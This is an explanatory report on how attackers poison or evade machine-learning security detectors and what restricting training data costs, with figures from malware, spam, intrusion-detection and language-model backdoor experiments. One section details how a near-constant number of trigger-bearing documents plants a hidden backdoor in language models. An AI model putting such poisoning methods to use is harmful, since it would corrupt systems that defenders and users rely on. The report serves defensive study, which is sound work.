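# Restricting the training data of security detectors: protection from poisoning and the cost in evasion

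## What do machine-learning detectors learn from, and how can attackers interfere?

A security detector is a machine-learning model that labels files, network traffic or messages as malicious or benign. Antivirus products, intrusion detection systems and spam filters use such models. Developers collect and label many examples, and a training algorithm finds the patterns that separate the two groups, so the developers do not have to write down what malware looks like.

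Many of those examples come from sources that attackers can add to. *Poisoning* means placing or altering training data so that the finished detector errs in the attacker's favour. Security teams respond with *restrictions*, rules that keep available samples out of training or limit their influence on the model. But a detector has to train on new and disguised malware to recognise it, and a restriction can keep those samples out too. That may help an attacker with *evasion*, which means changing a malicious sample so that an already trained detector classifies it as benign.

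### One file's path through the training loop

Suppose ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, reaches an office computer as an email attachment. Large security companies collect such files through their own infrastructure and telemetry from customers' machines, and exchange them under sharing agreements, according to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025). (EMBER2024 is a public benchmark of 3.2 million files for training and testing malware detectors.) Someone may also upload the file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products and shares the results. *FDM* (2026), a framework for building malware detectors, lists VirusTotal and malware repositories as sources of both malicious and benign samples.

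The file now needs a label. An analyst can supply one, but EMBER2024 includes 50,500 files for each week of collection, and Joyce and colleagues used antivirus scan results instead. They fetched the results within a day of a file's first upload and again at least 90 days later. They labeled a file malicious if at least five products flagged it and those products had no known ties, such as a shared engine or a data-sharing agreement. They labeled it benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after the first upload. They discarded files that met neither criterion.

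Waiting before labeling files matters because antivirus engines can miss malware at first. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 malicious files that no engine flagged initially but that enough engines flagged later for them to be labeled malicious. A detector trained on first-day labels, with every unflagged file labeled harmless, would have learned to treat those files as harmless.

Next, software turns the file into numbers, called features. For a Windows program, EMBER2024 uses 2,568 of them: the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, matches for 76 text patterns, details of the header and the digital signature, and 88 values that record errors and warnings from parsing the file. This is static analysis, which reads a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file in an isolated environment and records its behaviour, which takes much more time and computing power.

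Products often run static and dynamic models in sequence. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes a design that first checks files against signatures of known malware, then applies a static model, then a dynamic one. The static model can also filter the dynamic model's training data. Files with low static scores are treated as benign and files with high scores as malicious, and only the files in between are used to train the dynamic model. An attacker who can shift a file's static score can therefore influence whether the dynamic model trains on it.

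*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) represents each file as a list of numbers x with a label y, where 0 means benign and 1 means malware. The training algorithm fits a function f to the pairs (x, y), and f(x) is a malware score between 0 and 1. The deployed product flags every file whose score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more malware.

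Then the loop closes. At step t the developers hold a labelled training set D(t), and a new batch of unlabelled files U(t) arrives. They obtain labels for some or all of the batch. If L(t) stands for the newly labelled files, the next training set is

D(t+1) = D(t) ∪ L(t),

and the next detector learns from that. The ransomware from the office computer is now part of the training data of later versions, unless somebody takes it out. Most restrictions act at this step: they decide which files may enter L(t), or how much weight each of them gets.

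### Where an outsider can write into the loop

Ransomware attackers can add to a detector's training data simply by attacking someone. Hoffman (2021) makes the general point in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that attackers by definition shape the data that describe malicious behaviour. A vendor that excluded all attacker-made data would have no malware to train on.

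Attackers can interfere more deliberately by uploading files to shared repositories, because one upload can reach many vendors at once. The uploader does not normally choose the label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the example of malware, where attackers submit the files and antivirus signatures or other outside methods label them.

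An attacker who controls only a file's content can still control its label by choosing content that misleads the antivirus engines. Hoffman's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021), an earlier brief from the same centre, recounts a 2015 allegation that the antivirus company Kaspersky had uploaded fake malware samples to VirusTotal, designed to make rival products flag legitimate files. Kaspersky denied it.

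Attackers can also interfere with what other detectors learn. An intrusion detection system learns what normal activity looks like from traffic on the network it guards, so an intruder already inside can try to make it treat the intruder's activity as normal. Spam filters learn from email, which anyone can send. Vassilev and colleagues report several large campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through.

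### Poisoning and evasion

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning from evasion by when the attack happens and what the attacker must control. Poisoning happens during training and requires control over some of the training data. Evasion happens during deployment, when the model is already trained and the attacker controls only the samples it classifies. Two variants of poisoning matter for the rest of this report, and one of them requires access at both stages.

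| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Some training samples, sometimes their labels | The trained detector errs in the attacker's favour |
| Clean-label poisoning | Training | Some training samples, but not their labels | The same, though every planted sample carries its correct label |
| Backdoor | Training and deployment | Some training samples, and later the malicious sample | The detector passes any malicious sample that carries a chosen pattern |
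| Evasion | Deployment | The malicious sample only | The detector calls that sample benign |

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker creates by poisoning the training data and exploits later. In one experiment that Hoffman cites, tampering with one percent of the data was enough to plant one. But a detector can acquire much the same weakness without poisoning. In 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered an antivirus product made by Cylance and found that its model strongly associated certain sequences of characters with benign files. The model had learned this association in training because it was an efficient way to recognise legitimate software. When the researchers attached those characters to 384 malicious files, the model classified 84 percent of them as benign. Cylance disputed the researchers' claim that the bypass was universal and said it had fixed the flaw soon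 after hearing of it.

An evasive file of this kind is an *adversarial example*, a sample that someone has modified to make the detector misclassify it while keeping its function. The need to keep malware working seriously limits how attackers can modify it, and Hoffman notes that many laboratory attacks fail in practice because the altered program breaks or another defence catches it.

### The VirusTotal upload

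Poisoning can be hard to recognise even after someone has found the samples. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 case in which researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They traced it to a burst of uploads to VirusTotal. The samples had equivalent text strings, code that was between 74 and 98 percent similar, and the same compile time. Someone had run one original file through a tool that rewrites code into mutated variants. Some of the variants did not run but still received the original family's label.

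It is not known who did this or why. MITRE lists the actor as unknown and gives no motive in its summary. An earlier version of the entry, which survives in a code-repository change titled *added VirusTotal case-study*, also said that several vendors had begun to classify the files as that ransomware although most would not run, and that the mutants had "poisoned the dataset" that models use to identify the family. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's summary and files the case under poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a documented real-world attack intended to make detectors misclassify the family. Hoffman says only that it "may have been" an attempt to poison VirusTotal's data.

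Hoffman's caution fits the evidence better. The same uploads could have come from someone trying out a rewriting tool, or from someone checking which variants the engines missed in preparation for evasion. Also, the recorded effect was that engines labeled broken files as malware, and none of these accounts identifies a detector that later missed working ransomware. The case does establish that an unidentified outsider got a large batch of manufactured samples into a shared source and that antivirus vendors then labeled them as malware.

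### Four measures, with one example

Suppose a hypothetical detector is tested on 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files. It catches 950 of the malicious files, so its *detection rate*, the share of malicious samples caught, is 95 percent. It also wrongly flags 20 of the benign files, so its *false positive rate*, the share of benign samples wrongly flagged, is 0.2 percent. At that rate, a company whose computers open a million harmless files a day would get 2,000 false alarms a day, which is why vendors work hard to keep the false positive rate low.

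Now an attacker disguises the 950 files that the detector caught, and 190 of them get through. The *attack success rate* is 190 out of 950, or 20 percent. It excludes the 50 files that the detector had already missed, since they needed no disguise. The detector still catches 760 of all 1,000 files, so its detection rate under attack is 76 percent. The same attack can therefore appear in a paper as "20 percent" or "76 percent", depending on the measure.

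Half a year later, the team repeats the first test with newly collected files, none of them disguised to evade this detector specifically. The detection rate has fallen to 80 percent (800 of 1,000 malicious files) and the false positive rate has risen to 0.5 percent (50 of 10,000 benign files), although nobody has changed the model. The cause is *concept drift*, the change over time in malicious and benign samples that makes a fixed detector less accurate. The team could not distinguish drift from the attack by the detection rate alone, which falls from 95 to 80 percent under drift and from 95 to 76 percent under the attack.

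Drift is the reason for retraining, and retraining is what gives a poisoner a fresh chance with every batch.

### What a restriction can take away

Different restrictions on training data cause different losses, and the number of excluded files is a poor measure of them. Four losses should be considered separately, and the composition of EMBER2024 gives a rough idea of their size.

*Quantity* is the number of samples. Twelve malware families (groups of related programs) make up 34 percent of the malicious files in EMBER2024's training and test sets. Randomly deleting half of the files in each of these families would remove about 275,000 files but leave every family represented.

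*Variety* is the range of different kinds of samples in the data. Joyce and colleagues counted 6,787 families, of which 3,124 have five files or fewer. A rule that dropped these rare families would remove 46 percent of the families but at most 15,620 files, about 1 percent of those with a family label.

*Recency* is how close the newest training data are to the present. The last 12 weeks of EMBER2024 contain 75 malware families that appear at least ten times in that period and never in the preceding 52 weeks. A team that held new files back for 12 weeks, to inspect them or let their labels settle, would deploy a detector trained on no files from those families. Some delay is unavoidable. EMBER2024, for example, requires a scan at least 30 days after a file's first upload before labeling it benign.

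Finally, restricting the data can remove *examples of actual attacks*, samples that real attackers have disguised to evade detection. The closest equivalent in EMBER2024 is the set of 6,315 malicious files that every engine missed at first. They make up 0.2 percent of the dataset and are spread over all 64 weeks of collection, so a filter could delete them all with little effect on the file count or the age of the data. Developers can substitute artificial adversarial examples, but Hoffman warns that these may harden a detector against a different mix of attacks from the one it will face and leave it more exposed to the real ones.

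### The trade-off in policy writing

Hoffman describes the general problem in two briefs. In the earlier one, which explores a deliberately pessimistic scenario for competition between states, Hoffman observes that old attack data lose value as adversaries change tactics. Detectors must therefore keep taking in new data, but this ability to adapt also exposes them to being "mistrained". In the later brief, Hoffman extends this into an argument about accuracy and robustness, where robustness means reliable performance against deliberate deception.

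A model uses any pattern that helps it predict, including accidental ones like Cylance's character sequences. Hardening stops the model from relying on patterns that an attacker could exploit, but those patterns were useful, so accuracy on ordinary samples tends to fall. In most applications, the developer must therefore choose between everyday performance and protection from a rare adversary. A security detector's everyday task is to catch adversaries, so its developer must choose which kinds of attack to guard against. Hoffman cites experiments by Novo and Morla in which training on altered traffic between malware and its controllers improved detection of altered traffic but worsened detection of unaltered traffic. Hoffman concludes that close supervision and hardening make it harder for a continuously adapting antivirus system to detect new malware.

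Restricting training data is a form of hardening that limits the samples a model can learn from, while other forms limit the patterns it may use. The excluded samples may include disguised malware, so a team that restricts data to protect against poisoning can lose some robustness to evasion, in addition to any loss in ordinary accuracy.

Hoffman's brief is a policy argument that draws on other people's experiments, and it does not measure that trade-off. Hoffman acknowledges that security applications make up only a tiny fraction of robustness research. Hoffman also does not recommend collecting everything, and argues that defenders cannot assume more data will produce a robust detector unless intelligence about current threats guides what they collect.

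## How much poisoned data does it take to mislead a detector?

The amount depends mainly on which mistake the attacker wants. In one experiment, five poisoned samples in a training set of about 33,000 were enough to make most of the tested detectors flag one chosen app. Making the same detectors much worse overall took hundreds or thousands of samples.

### Malware with benign labels

The simplest poison is malware labelled as benign. The training algorithm cannot detect wrong labels, so if most files with a certain trait are labelled benign, the model will associate that trait with harmless files.

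Attackers can get malware labeled benign by evading whatever assigns the labels. Košťál and Jureček (2026) simulated this in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They ran real Windows malware from 17 families through automatic tools that disguise programs, producing 44,347 adversarial examples. They then imagined a vendor that labels new files with an existing classifier and trains a new detector on the results, so any disguised file that evades the old classifier enters the new training set as benign. They varied the proportion of disguised files in the training data from 0.1 to 20 percent, and the proportion of those files that were mislabeled from none to all.

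Without poison, the new detector missed 26.1 percent of the disguised files that the researchers had kept for testing. When mislabelled disguised files made up 0.5 percent of the training data, it missed 92.8 percent. Its F1 score on ordinary test files, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed at 0.996. A team that tested the detector only on ordinary malware would have noticed nothing. Nor did all the labels have to be wrong. Once a fifth of the disguised files carried benign labels, evasion rose at every amount of poison tested. (With correct labels, the same files made evasion harder.)

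The jump from 26.1 to 92.8 percent is probably due in part to the data. The 17 families contain many near-duplicates, and a detector trained on them caught only 27.5 percent of the malware in the researchers' second, more varied collection. A detector trained on that second collection without poison already missed 72.9 percent of disguised files, so poisoning had less room to raise the miss rate. The training and test files also came from the same disguising tools, so the detector may have needed only a few examples to learn a tool's traces. The researchers did not check that the disguised programs still ran.

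### Making a detector flag legitimate files

Attackers can also get harmless files labelled as malicious. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) presents AndroVenom, a method that takes a harmless Android app and hides inside it a tiny file that antivirus engines already detect as malicious. The file does nothing when the app runs, but the engines detect it and flag the whole app. The team uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal, and on average 13 of the 62 engines flagged each one. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 control apps, which the team had unpacked and repacked without adding the file.

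A detector trained on these labels has no information about the reason for them, because the feature extractors that the team studied ignore the part of the app that contains the file. The poisoned app therefore has the same features as the original, ordinary app but a malicious label. The training algorithm fits that label by raising the scores of ordinary apps. The vendor must then either accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more malware.

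Lan and colleagues simulated the training stage to avoid contaminating VirusTotal further. They used about 41,000 apps, four-fifths of them for training, and extracted features with three established methods: Drebin (permissions, network addresses and calls to system functions), MaMaDroid (sequences of calls) and MalScan (the network of calls between functions). The table gives results at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and its last column shows a separate attack on a single app, TikTok.

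| Detector | Detection rate without poison | With 1% poison | With 20% poison | Runs in which five poisoned samples got TikTok flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 23.4% | 0% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 71.8% | 0% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 7.9% | 60% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 40.8% | 90% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 56.2% | 80% |

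Poisoning 1 percent of the training set took 328 apps. The paper's abstract overstates the effect at this level by calling it denial of service. Four of the five detectors lost less than four percentage points in detection rate. The neural network lost almost 12, but its rate varied by about as much between repeated runs. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, no detector lost more than about two points.

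The attack on TikTok needed far less poison. The researchers added slightly altered copies of the app, labelled malicious, to the training set. These copies surround the real app in feature space, so a model that fits them tends to flag the real app too, while few other apps are close enough to be affected. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, five copies, or 0.015 percent of the training set, got TikTok flagged in 80 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the detector. At the stricter setting in the table, two detectors never flagged it, and even 1,000 copies made no difference for the linear model. The researchers tried only one target app, and altered its features directly instead of building modified apps.

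An attacker can make a spam filter flag legitimate messages without any wrong labels in the training data. Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) shows this with SpamBayes, a filter that learns a spam score for every word. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and the recipient correctly marks it as spam. The filter then learns higher spam scores for those words and starts to flag legitimate mail that contains them. In Nelson's experiments, adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter unusable.

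### Clean-label backdoors

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the detector to miss malware that carries a chosen pattern and to handle everything else as before. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this using only correctly labeled data. The attacker adds the pattern, a particular combination of feature values, to harmless programs and submits them to the shared sources that vendors train on. Antivirus engines correctly label these programs benign. Later the attacker puts the same pattern on malware. The attacker must therefore control the content of some harmless files and of the malware, and know which features the detector uses.

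The method works because many benign files in the training data contain the pattern and little or no malware does, so the model can reduce its error by treating the pattern as evidence that a file is benign. The strength of this effect depends on the number of poisoned files and on how many ordinary files share some of the pattern's values, because those ordinary files counteract the poisoning. The strongest patterns in these experiments combined features that heavily influence the model with values that were only weak evidence for either class.

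Severi and colleagues trained their detectors on 600,000 Windows programs, each described by 2,351 features. In their most effective attack on a tree-based detector, they added a pattern of eight features to 6,000 of those files, or 1 percent. The detector then caught less than 3 percent of malware carrying the pattern, while a detector trained on clean data had caught all of it. With 1,500 poisoned files, the detector still caught less than half of this malware. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percent on average.

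Those figures assume an attacker who can give any feature any value that occurs in benign files, which real programs do not allow. The researchers' tool for marking actual Windows programs could reliably set only 17 features. When attackers with this limit and no direct access to the model poisoned 1 percent of the data, the detectors still caught about 45 to 57 percent of marked malware. A pattern designed to blend in with ordinary software was less effective, and detectors caught 83 to 85 percent of marked malware even when the attacker knew the model. The marking also damaged some of the malware, and only 61 to 66 percent of the marked malicious programs kept their harmful behaviour. In attacks on other file types, a PDF detector caught 21 percent of marked malware with 1.5 percent poison, and an Android detector caught 43 percent with 2 percent poison.

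### Slow poisoning of a model of normal traffic

Intrusion detectors that flag departures from normal traffic don't require labelled attacks, so an attacker can poison them just by contributing some of the traffic they learn from.

Consider a simple detector that records the average of past traffic and flags anything further than a distance R from it. An attacker keeps sending traffic just inside the limit, always on the same side. The average moves that way, and the limit moves with it. Suppose the attacker supplies a share p of all new traffic, and the rest stays centred where it always was. When the average has moved by a distance d, the attacker's traffic pulls it outward in proportion to pR and ordinary traffic pulls it back in proportion to (1 − p)d. The two balance at

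d = R · p / (1 − p).

With 5 percent of the traffic, the attacker can move the average by only about a twentieth of R. Moving it by R takes half the traffic. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, a mathematical study of this kind of detector, is consistent with this. It concludes that poisoning is effective if nothing constrains the attacker, but that limits on the attacker's control of the traffic can make it arbitrarily difficult.

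Other detectors are easier to shift. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied one that watches for floods of traffic crossing a backbone network. The data came from Abilene, a US network with 12 nodes. The detector measures the volume of traffic on every link and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. It treats variation along the top four directions as normal. It raises an alarm when ‖r‖² exceeds a threshold, where r is the part of a new measurement that those four directions do not account for.

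An attacker who plans to flood a route first sends irregular bursts of junk traffic along it. The bursts make the volume on that route vary more, so at the next retraining one of the detector's four "normal" directions turns towards that route. Much of the flood then lies along a direction that the detector accepts, and the remainder is small. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier paper by the same team, measured the effect of one week of this poisoning. The detector missed 4 percent of floods when it had trained on clean data, 8 percent after the junk had raised traffic on the route's links by an average of 4 percent, and 24 percent after an average rise of 10 percent.

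The detector retrains every week and leaves out measurements that the current model has flagged. This simple filter may block large bursts, so a patient attacker starts with a little junk and adds slightly more each week. Each new model learns from the previous week's junk and therefore accepts more than the one before. When the volume grew by 5 percent a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50 percent chance of getting a flood through. Nelson later compared weekly growth rates from 1 to 15 percent. Rates of 5 and 15 percent significantly increased the number of missed floods within a few weeks. Slower growth took many weeks but was harder to notice.

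### Does clean data dilute the poison?

Commercial malware detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to Severi and colleagues. An attacker who had to poison one percent of 100 million files would need to get a million files into a vendor's data, which is a lot. But if the attacker needs a fixed number of files rather than a fixed percentage, a large training set gives no protection.

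For language models, the number of poisoned documents needed does seem to be roughly fixed, regardless of the size of the model and its training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 did at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

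In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, and the backdoor slowly weakened. A malware detector that retrains on all its accumulated files would not get that benefit, because the poisoned files stay in the training set.

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a small language model wrote 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer in German. The lists contained no German words, and every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for users who had other names or gave none. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a message mentioned Michael, and never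 otherwise.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name always occur together, so the model could link German to either, and linking it to the task requires a smaller change. The clean lists show the same task without any tendency towards German, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

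L is the fraction of the trained behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of about 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. Adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves L at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed about 0.06, however much clean data is added.

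The paper also tests an image classifier, which is closer to a malware detector. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training, the patch made the classifier read those digits as 7 almost every time, but it did so for only 9.8 percent of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which were not in the poisoned data. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that figure to 60.5 percent. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2 percent. So the clean data spread an existing backdoor to new kinds of image, but only when they resembled the poisoned data.

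Diluting poisoned data with clean data sometimes protects a model. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier research in which poisoning less than about 5 percent of the human preference data used to train a language model did not produce a general backdoor.

### From language models to malware detectors

Neither team tested a malware detector, and only some of their findings are likely to apply to one. The trigger phrase in Souly and colleagues' experiment was absent from the clean text, so extra clean text did not contradict it. Clean files are similarly unlikely to contradict a rare combination of feature values in software. A malware training set also always contains many ordinary files without the attacker's pattern, which may supply the contrast that Clarke and colleagues found to matter. If so, a team that checked a suspicious batch of files by training on it alone could underestimate the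 danger.

Many malware detectors are collections of decision trees with a limited number of branches. The detector that Severi and colleagues attacked had 100 trees with up to 31 endpoints each, and Košťál and Jureček required every endpoint to cover at least 50 training files. A pattern that only a few files share may never get its own branch, especially in a larger and more varied training set, where more useful distinctions compete for the limited branches.

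In the AndroVenom experiments, Lan and colleagues also ran their general attack on a small training set of 800 apps, where 160 mislabelled apps cut the linear model's detection rate from 60.5 to 19.2 percent. In the large training set, which had 40 times as many apps, 328 mislabelled apps cut it only from 60.1 to 56.9 percent. The difference is too large for variation between runs to explain. Yet in the same large set, five copies of TikTok were often enough to mislead the detector. The likely reason is that thousands of correctly labelled apps offset the false evidence that ordinary apps are malicious, while very few are similar enough to TikTok to offset the copies.

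More data therefore probably protects a detector's general accuracy better than it protects against backdoors or attacks on a single file. How much it protects malware detectors against backdoors is unknown. Severi and colleagues kept the training set at 600,000 files and varied the number of poisoned ones, so we can't tell from their results whether 6,000 poisoned files would still be enough in a training set of 60 million.

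### Poisoning outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence that anyone has successfully poisoned a working detector. The mutated ransomware on VirusTotal and the mass emails to Gmail were at most attempts. Nelson reproduces several real emails that look like the attack on SpamBayes, with many rare words and no advertisement or other payload. But one of them repeats its words often, and Nelson suggests that the sender may have been trying to get around rules against messages with too many different words, which would be evasion rather than poisoning.

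The 160 apps that Lan and colleagues uploaded to VirusTotal are better evidence for one step of poisoning, getting apps mislabeled, because real engines gave them the wrong labels. VirusTotal deleted the apps at the team's request, and the team did not test whether any vendor's detector had learned from them.

The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance. A good backdoor barely changes a detector's accuracy on ordinary files, so routine testing would not reveal it, and a vendor that found one might not announce it. Attackers may also rarely try to plant one. Severi and colleagues point out that a backdoor takes more initial computation than evasion, though it can then work for many malware samples and against several detectors. An attacker who can already get a disguised file past today's detector has less reason to spend months influencing the next one.

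## Which limits do teams place on training data, and what do they cost?

Many limits on training data don't depend on what a sample contains. A team can accept or reject a file based on who supplied it, how many antivirus engines agree on its label, how many other files came from the same source, or how long ago it arrived. These rules are simpler than filters based on content, but they all exclude some real malware along with the poison and miss some kinds of poisoning.

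### Trusted sources

A strict version of this rule accepts benign programs only from known software publishers, and malware only from the vendor's own customers and established partners. This keeps out strangers' uploads, including the mutated ransomware that appeared on VirusTotal in 2020 and the harmless programs that Severi and colleagues' backdoor relies on.

Trusted sources can still pass on an attacker's files. A vendor's customers report the malware that attackers send them, and a partner may have collected its samples from the same repository that the vendor avoids. Accepting data only from trusted sources gives an intrusion detector almost no protection, because an intruder's traffic comes from inside the one network that the detector learns from.

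The main loss is variety in the training data. A malware family that circulates where the vendor has few customers may never reach the vendor. Benign files also become less varied, and a detector trained only on programs from large publishers may flag harmless ones from small developers. The rule can also remove examples of actual attacks, because a victim who uploads a strange file to a public scanner may be the first to supply a sample of malware disguised in a new way.

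### Agreement between engines

EMBER2024 labels a file malicious only if at least five engines flag it, and benign only if none do. Rules like this protect against isolated mistakes. If each of 62 engines wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless files, independently of the others, only about 1 in 2,500 harmless files would get five or more flags.

The calculation fails when engines make the same mistake for the same reason. An average of 13 engines flagged each of Lan and colleagues' AndroVenom apps because of one hidden file. A five-engine rule would have accepted most of these labels. A higher threshold might have rejected them, but it would also have rejected more real malware. No threshold helps against clean-label poisoning, because the engines label every planted sample correctly.

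This rule removes the files that engines disagree about. If three engines flag a disguised program, it has too many flags to count as benign and too few to count as malicious, so the team excludes it. New and disguised malware is especially likely to get mixed results, so the team mostly loses recent samples and examples of actual attacks. A detector trained on the remaining files learns mainly from malware that existing products already catch.

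### Caps on each source

A cap limits the number or share of samples that one supplier can contribute. It works best against attacks that need many samples. A cap of 5 percent, for example, would stop one supplier from moving a detector's average of normal traffic very far. But an attacker with ten accounts could still supply half of the training data.

Caps also do little against attacks that need only a few samples. No practical cap would have excluded the five altered copies of TikTok.

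If each supplier's files resemble one another, a cap on files per supplier mostly reduces the quantity of training data. It can also reduce variety when the supplier is a large repository. A team that randomly keeps half of a repository's files loses about half of the malware families that have only one file there. A cap on each malware family avoids this because it removes files only from families that have many, but the team must first work out which family each file belongs to.

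### Waiting and freezing

A team can also hold every new sample for a fixed time before training on it. In that time, antivirus engines may correct their labels, and someone may notice a suspicious burst of uploads. Waiting only delays the effect of poison that attracts no attention, such as a clean-label backdoor or junk traffic that grows slowly over many weeks. It also keeps the newest samples out of the training data.

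Freezing means training the model once and never updating it. Later poisoning can't reach the model, but any backdoor already in it stays for as long as the team uses it. A frozen detector's training data first becomes outdated. Over time, it also falls behind in variety and in examples of actual attacks, because it never includes new families or disguises.

In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) measured how much performance detectors lose when frozen, using five collections of malicious and benign files. They trained detectors on the oldest files in each collection and tested them on later ones. The table gives their results for XGBoost, a common method for building a detector from many small decision trees. Each entry shows the detection rate, with the false positive rate in brackets. The fourth column assumes regular retraining with correct labels for every new file, which no real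 team would have. In the last column, the detector labelled the new files itself.

| Collection | Test period | Frozen | Retrained on correct labels | Retrained on its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, Drebin features | 18 months | 34.4% (0.66%) | 58.8% (0.52%) | 43.4% (0.24%) |
| Android apps, APIGraph features | 66 months | 57.3% (0.97%) | 82.4% (0.67%) | 77.8% (2.26%) |
| Windows programs, BODMAS | 6 months | 98.8% (0.30%) | 99.4% (0.21%) | 99.4% (0.24%) |
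| Windows programs, EMBER (2018) | 11 months | 88.6% (3.58%) | 89.9% (3.46%) | 91.3% (4.45%) |
| PDF files | 6 weeks | 96.8% (0.14%) | 99.0% (0.09%) | 98.0% (0.10%) |

Freezing lowered the detection rate by about 25 percentage points on the Android apps and by about one point or less on the Windows programs. The test periods differ, so this does not prove that Windows malware changes more slowly. In each of the five collections, the false positive rates of the frozen and retrained detectors differed by no more than 0.3 points, so a team that judged its frozen detector by complaints about false alarms would have had little warning of the drop in detection. Alam and colleagues found that malware drifts more than benign software does, which is consistent with malware writers having a reason to change their programs to avoid detection.

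Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, found a similar gap in a narrower task, telling two families of Android malware apart. They sorted one family's files by date and split them into batches of 50. They then trained a neural network either on the first batch only or from scratch on each batch, adding files from the second family each time. Averaged over 20 pairings of families, the network trained only on the first batch was right 82.5 percent of the time and the retrained networks 96.7 percent.

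Half of each test set was the same 20 files from the second family, which did not change over time, so accuracy on the changing family probably fell by about twice as much as the averages suggest. The absolute figures are less reliable, because each network trained on only 60 files and the researchers tuned every network on the test data.

Neither study delayed new samples by a fixed number of weeks, so the effect of waiting has to be inferred. In the 2018 Windows data, the frozen detector's training files were up to eleven months old by the end of the test, and it lost 1.3 points on average. With a three-month wait, a detector on similar data would probably have lost no more than that. In the Android collection with Drebin features, the training files were at least six months old throughout the test and the loss was 24 points, so waiting could cause a large loss there. An average can also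 understate the danger from new families, such as the 75 that appeared in the last 12 weeks of EMBER2024.

Between constant retraining and none, teams can retrain only when a statistical check finds that new files differ from earlier ones. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tried this. With one such check, the neural network averaged 94.8 percent accuracy, and the researchers trained 58 percent fewer models. Retraining less often gives an attacker fewer chances to poison the detector. However, a burst of poisoned files also changes the data, so it could trigger retraining just as the poison arrives.

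### Detectors that label their own training data

Teams sometimes have to wait because correct labels take time to produce. Alam and colleagues cite long queues for automated analysis and a shortage of human analysts. Their method, ADAPT, saves analysts' time by *pseudo-labelling*, in which the current detector labels new files and the next version trains on those labels.

Each month the detector estimates how likely every new file is to be malware. ADAPT labels a file malicious if that probability exceeds a threshold τ_m, and benign if the probability that it is harmless exceeds another threshold, τ_b. It leaves the remaining files out. The thresholds follow the detector's confidence. For malware, the update is

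new τ_m = λ · μ_m + (1 − λ) · τ_m

where μ_m is the detector's average confidence in the files that it currently calls malware, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the threshold adjusts. The benign threshold changes in the same way. The detector then retrains on the original labelled files, the newly labelled ones and artificial samples that combine features of existing files.

On the APIGraph apps, the best starting thresholds were 0.96 to 0.98 for benign apps and 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. The researchers accept this imbalance because disguised malware can look benign, while developers of benign apps have no reason to imitate malware.

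Alam and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, with one fixed, high threshold for both labels. False alarms fell slightly, but the detectors missed more malware over the first six months, even though nobody was trying to evade them. The miss rate rose from 26.6 to 31.2 percent for a random forest, from 21.4 to 25.1 percent for a neural network and from 16.0 to 16.8 percent for XGBoost. They attribute the increase to changed malware that the stricter rule kept out of the training data.

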